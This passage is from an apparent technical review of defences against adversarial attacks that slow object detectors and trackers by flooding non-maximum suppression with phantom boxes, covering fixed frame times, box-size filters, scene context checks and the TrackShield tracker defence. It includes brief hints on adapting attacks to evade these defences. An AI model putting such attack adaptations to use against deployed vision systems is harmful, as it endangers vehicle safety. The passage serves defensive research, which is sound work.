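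That verdict on fixed frame times depends on unusually slow software. With TensorRT on the Jetson Orin NX, Overload raised the time for YOLOv8s from 18.2 to only 21.7 milliseconds. If that were close to the worst case, making every frame take 22 milliseconds would add less than 4 milliseconds to a normal frame. A fixed time would be useless for YOLOv5s on the Xavier NX, where every frame would take over 400 milliseconds. Knowing the fixed time doesn't help an attacker if it covers the true worst case, but measuring one slow attack doesn't establish what the worst case is.

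NMS could also stop as soon as it had kept enough boxes. With 24,000 candidates and a final list of 300, it would need at most 7.2 million comparisons instead of 288 million. The gain on a GPU would probably be smaller, because stopping early means processing the boxes in order instead of all at once. Stopping early wouldn't change the final list, so the false positives would remain.

The Ultralytics code already has a time limit for NMS. If processing a batch takes too long, the code skips the remaining images. Gu and colleagues point out that those images then get no results instead of late ones.

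### Checking the reported boxes

A detector can discard boxes below a minimum size. The minimum that Wang and colleagues tried barely helped against Daedalus, but the stricter one in Microsoft's Azure service defeated the attack by Chen and colleagues. Azure's minimum is 5% of the image, or a box of about 143 by 143 pixels in a 640 by 640 image, so a car with this filter would miss most pedestrians. An attacker who knew about the filter could raise the scores of large candidate boxes only. NMS would keep fewer of these, but even a few dozen would make the output useless. The filter saves time only if it runs before NMS.

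**Scene context.** A system could reject objects that don't belong in a scene, such as a boat on a motorway. But an attacker can choose phantom objects that fit the scene, and these may be easier to create. In a small test in *Can't Slow me Down*, an attack produced more phantom cars than boats on a racetrack and more boats than cars on a beach.

In 2022, Yin and colleagues published attacks designed to evade context checks. Nguyen and colleagues, apparently describing the same work, say that the attacker knew the architecture of the defending network but not its parameters. Context checks are one of the few defences here that researchers have deliberately attacked, although those attacks did not aim to flood NMS.

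A tracker that checks for consistency across frames already filters out many flickering boxes, but not phantoms that a universal perturbation holds in place. Gu and colleagues list methods that use differences between frames to find adversarial patches, but say that nobody has tested them against attacks meant to cause delay. Another method compares a traffic sign with older Street View pictures of the same place and takes a majority vote. It stopped every attack in its designers' tests, but it only works for permanent objects, because a real parked car would be missing from the older pictures just as a phantom one would.

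*TrackShield* (2026) defends against SlowTrack by limiting how many boxes and tracks the tracker compares at each stage. When the counts look abnormal, it also restricts new tracks and deletes tracks that are probably phantoms. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the defence cut tracking time under attack from 139.9 to 6.3 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Orin. The share of frames that took longer than 50 milliseconds fell from 100% to 0.7%.

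The defence takes about 1 millisecond per frame. On clean video, a cautious setting lowered tracking accuracy (MOTA) by about 1 point, but the most aggressive setting lowered it from 57.2 to 14.7. The defence didn't restore tracking accuracy under attack, so it mainly protects timing. The tests used existing attacks, not new ones computed against the defence.
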